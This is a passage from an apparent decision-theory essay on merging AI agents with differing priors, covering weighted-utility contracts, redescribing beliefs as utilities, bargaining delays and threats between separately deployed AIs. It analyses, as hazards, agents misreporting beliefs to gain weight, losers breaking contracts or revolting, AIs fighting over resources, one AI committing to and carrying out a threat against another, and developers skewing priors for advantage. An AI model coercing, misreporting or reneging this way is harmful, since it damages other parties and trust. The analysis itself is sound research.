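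Critch and Russell assume that when the parties create the successor, they have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. By Aumann's theorem, parties who still disagree at this point must have different priors. If they haven't reached this point, one may be betting against a better-informed opponent, which the no-trade theorem gives good reason to avoid. Critch suggests that the parties might then trade information for influence, with Alice accepting a lower weight in return for something Bob knows, but he does not work out a procedure.

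The parties also need to know that the beliefs in the contract are the ones they actually hold. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red but reports 50%, while Bob honestly reports 10%. If the cake is red, their weights are in the ratio 5 to 1 and Alice gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 5 to 9 and the robot splits the cake evenly, because the weighted sum is 20 × (5 + 9) = 280 for an even split and 30 × 9 = 270 for giving it all to Bob. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than he would get from a simple agreement to share. Critch lists such misreporting among the unsolved problems. Agents that can read each other's priors would not have to rely on reports, so this is one way transparency makes merging easier without bringing the priors closer together.

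When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, so he would do better to break the contract and demand half, even if he still thinks it was reasonable to sign. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled.

The temptation grows when the successor goes on making decisions, because each party's weight keeps being multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. The weights shift in the same proportions as the wealth of agents with logarithmic utilities who keep betting, so a party whose predictions are consistently worse can lose almost all its influence. It could recover if its predictions improved, unless it had given zero probability to something that happened. If AI 1's combination opens the safe, AI 2's weight falls to zero, and a Pareto-optimal successor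 would ignore AI 2's interests from then on, even in unrelated matters. AI 2 accepted this in advance because it was certain it would never happen. If it had given AI 1's guess even a 1% chance, the weights would have moved to 90 to 1 in AI 1's favor.

How much the temptation matters depends on what the loser can still do. In the merger Dai first proposed, both AIs transfer all their assets to the successor, so a disappointed AI has little left to fight with. The successor has no reason to depart from the original plan, since carrying it out requires the shifting weights. Two countries that jointly own an AI system are in a different position. Critch and Russell hope that shared systems will look attractive enough to keep countries out of an arms race, but the countries will still have armies after the system starts to favour one of them. A contract could guarantee each party a minimum weight,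 which would make the loser less likely to revolt. But since each party expects to be the winner, each would expect to give up more for the guarantee than it was worth.

### Treating a difference in belief as a difference in caring

Another proposal is to redescribe differences in priors, before the merger, as differences in how much the agents care about various possibilities. It relies on the fact that an agent's choices may not show whether it thinks an event is likely or cares a great deal about what happens if the event occurs. If every difference in priors can be redescribed this way, then any two agents can have a common prior, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to them.

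In the cake example, we can give both parties a probability of 1/2 for red without changing their choices if we also rescale their utilities. We multiply Alice's by 1.8 if the cake is red and by 0.2 if it is green, and do the reverse for Bob. Getting the whole red cake is still worth 0.5 × 1.8 × 30 = 27 to Alice. A successor that adds the new utilities with fixed, equal weights will give Alice the red cake and Bob the green one, because on seeing red it counts her interests nine times as heavily as his. This is Critch and Russell's policy with the factor of nine moved from the weights into the utilities.

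The redescription fails if the chosen common prior gives zero probability to something one of the agents considers possible. If the AIs at the safe adopted AI 2's prior, AI 1's guess would have probability zero, and multiplying zero by any degree of caring cannot give 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. They could use the average of their priors instead. AI 1 would then give its own guess a probability of 0.45 and care twice as much as before about what happens if the guess is right, so the product would still be 2.7. AI 1 would not care at all about the case in which AI 2's guess is right, so the successor could give AI 2 everything in that case.

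Hanson objects in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that rescaling utilities can make two identical priors different just as well as it can make two different priors the same. The rescaling is therefore no evidence that agents have, or should have, a common prior.

Economists have met the same problem in work on state-dependent utility, which lets the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. For instance, money may be worth less to a person who is dying. Mongin shows that the impossibility results disappear if utilities can vary with the state without restriction. But an agent's choices then no longer determine its probabilities, because a change in its utilities can offset any change in its probabilities. He thinks accepting this would weaken Bayesian theory. With a theory that allows some dependence on the state but still determines the agent's probabilities, he again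 derived impossibility results, though they needed stronger technical assumptions and held only for some states.

Hanson's objection matters little for agents that only want to merge, because a successor needs instructions for choosing and both descriptions give it the same ones. But the descriptions assign different probabilities to what will happen. If the successor's owners ask for the probability that the cake will be red, the answer of 1/2 reflects only which common prior the parties happened to pick. The redescription therefore helps two agents act together but doesn't bring them closer to agreement about the world.

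### Bargaining over the terms

Pareto-optimality does not determine the starting weights. As Critch observes, a successor that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, though nobody would expect the second party to agree to it. The parties have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare any offer with what it could get by refusing. Different priors can also affect this bargaining, because the parties may disagree about what would happen if they failed to agree.

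Suppose two AIs could fight over some resources instead of merging. A fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, and each AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the rest. Each then expects to get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the original resources by fighting. No fixed division can give both AIs that much, so they may fight even though both know that fighting is wasteful.

They could do better by betting on a small contest or a simulation that would show who would have won the war. If they bound themselves to give everything to the winner, each would expect 0.8 without any destruction. This is the cake policy again, and it also depends on the loser keeping its word. Both must also agree that the test is a good one, since an AI that trusted its chances in a real war but not in the simulation would refuse.

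Disagreement about bargaining power can also delay a settlement. Suppose two AIs are dividing one unit of resources over several rounds. In each round, chance decides which of them makes an offer, and the other accepts or waits. Each round of delay destroys a tenth of what is left, and if they reach the last round without a deal, the one that makes the offer can take almost everything that remains. Each AI believes it has an 80% chance of making the offer in any future round, and both know they disagree.

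With one round to come, each agent expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from waiting. Together they would need 1.44 to settle now, but there is only 1 to divide, so they wait. The table shows the same calculation for earlier rounds.

| Rounds still to come | What each expects from waiting | Total needed to settle now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.30 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.17 | Wait |
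| 4 | 0.52 | 1.05 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.94 | Settle |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.93 | Settle |

With five or more rounds to come, they settle at once. Waiting until the last round would now destroy too much, and making the offer in an earlier round is worth little, because the AI that makes it must still leave the other at least what the other expects from waiting. Each AI may be as optimistic as before, but its optimism now gives it little reason to wait. The economist Muhamet Yildiz proved more generally in 2003 that parties agree immediately if they will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough. A difference in priors is therefore more dangerous close to a deadline than in an open-ended negotiation.

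### Systems that stay separate

Agents that do not merge will still interact, and mismatched priors can then cause harm that no contract has addressed. Suppose two developers each deploy an AI, and one AI considers threatening the other. The target would lose 3 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. It doesn't know whether the threatener can commit to carrying out the threat, so it gives in only if it puts the probability above 0.3. A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to give in, because carrying out the threat is bad for both.

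If both AIs reason from the same probability, the threatener never carries out a threat. If that probability is 0.5, the target gives in. If it is 0.2, the threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat. But suppose the threatener's developer built it to assume 0.5, while the target's developer chose 0.2. The threatener then expects the target to give in and commits to the threat. The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

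The harm comes from the threatener's false assumption that the target shares its prior. If the threatener could read the target's prior, it would see the 0.2 and make no threat, and neither prior would have to change. But inspection would also give developers a reason to choose priors for their effect on others. A target that visibly thinks commitment unlikely is safer from threats than one with a more accurate prior, so its developer might deliberately set that probability low. The threatener's developer would object, and if each side kept adjusting its AI to gain an advantage, neither prior would reflect anyone's honest view of the evidence.

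Developers could instead agree in advance on how their AIs will form probabilities in the most dangerous kinds of encounter. A good rule would use only data that both AIs can see and select the probability that best fits those data by a measure the developers have agreed on. The AIs would then have a common prior, by convention, for that one type of question and could still disagree about everything else. Averaging the probabilities that the AIs report would not be enough, because the target would gain by reporting a low one.
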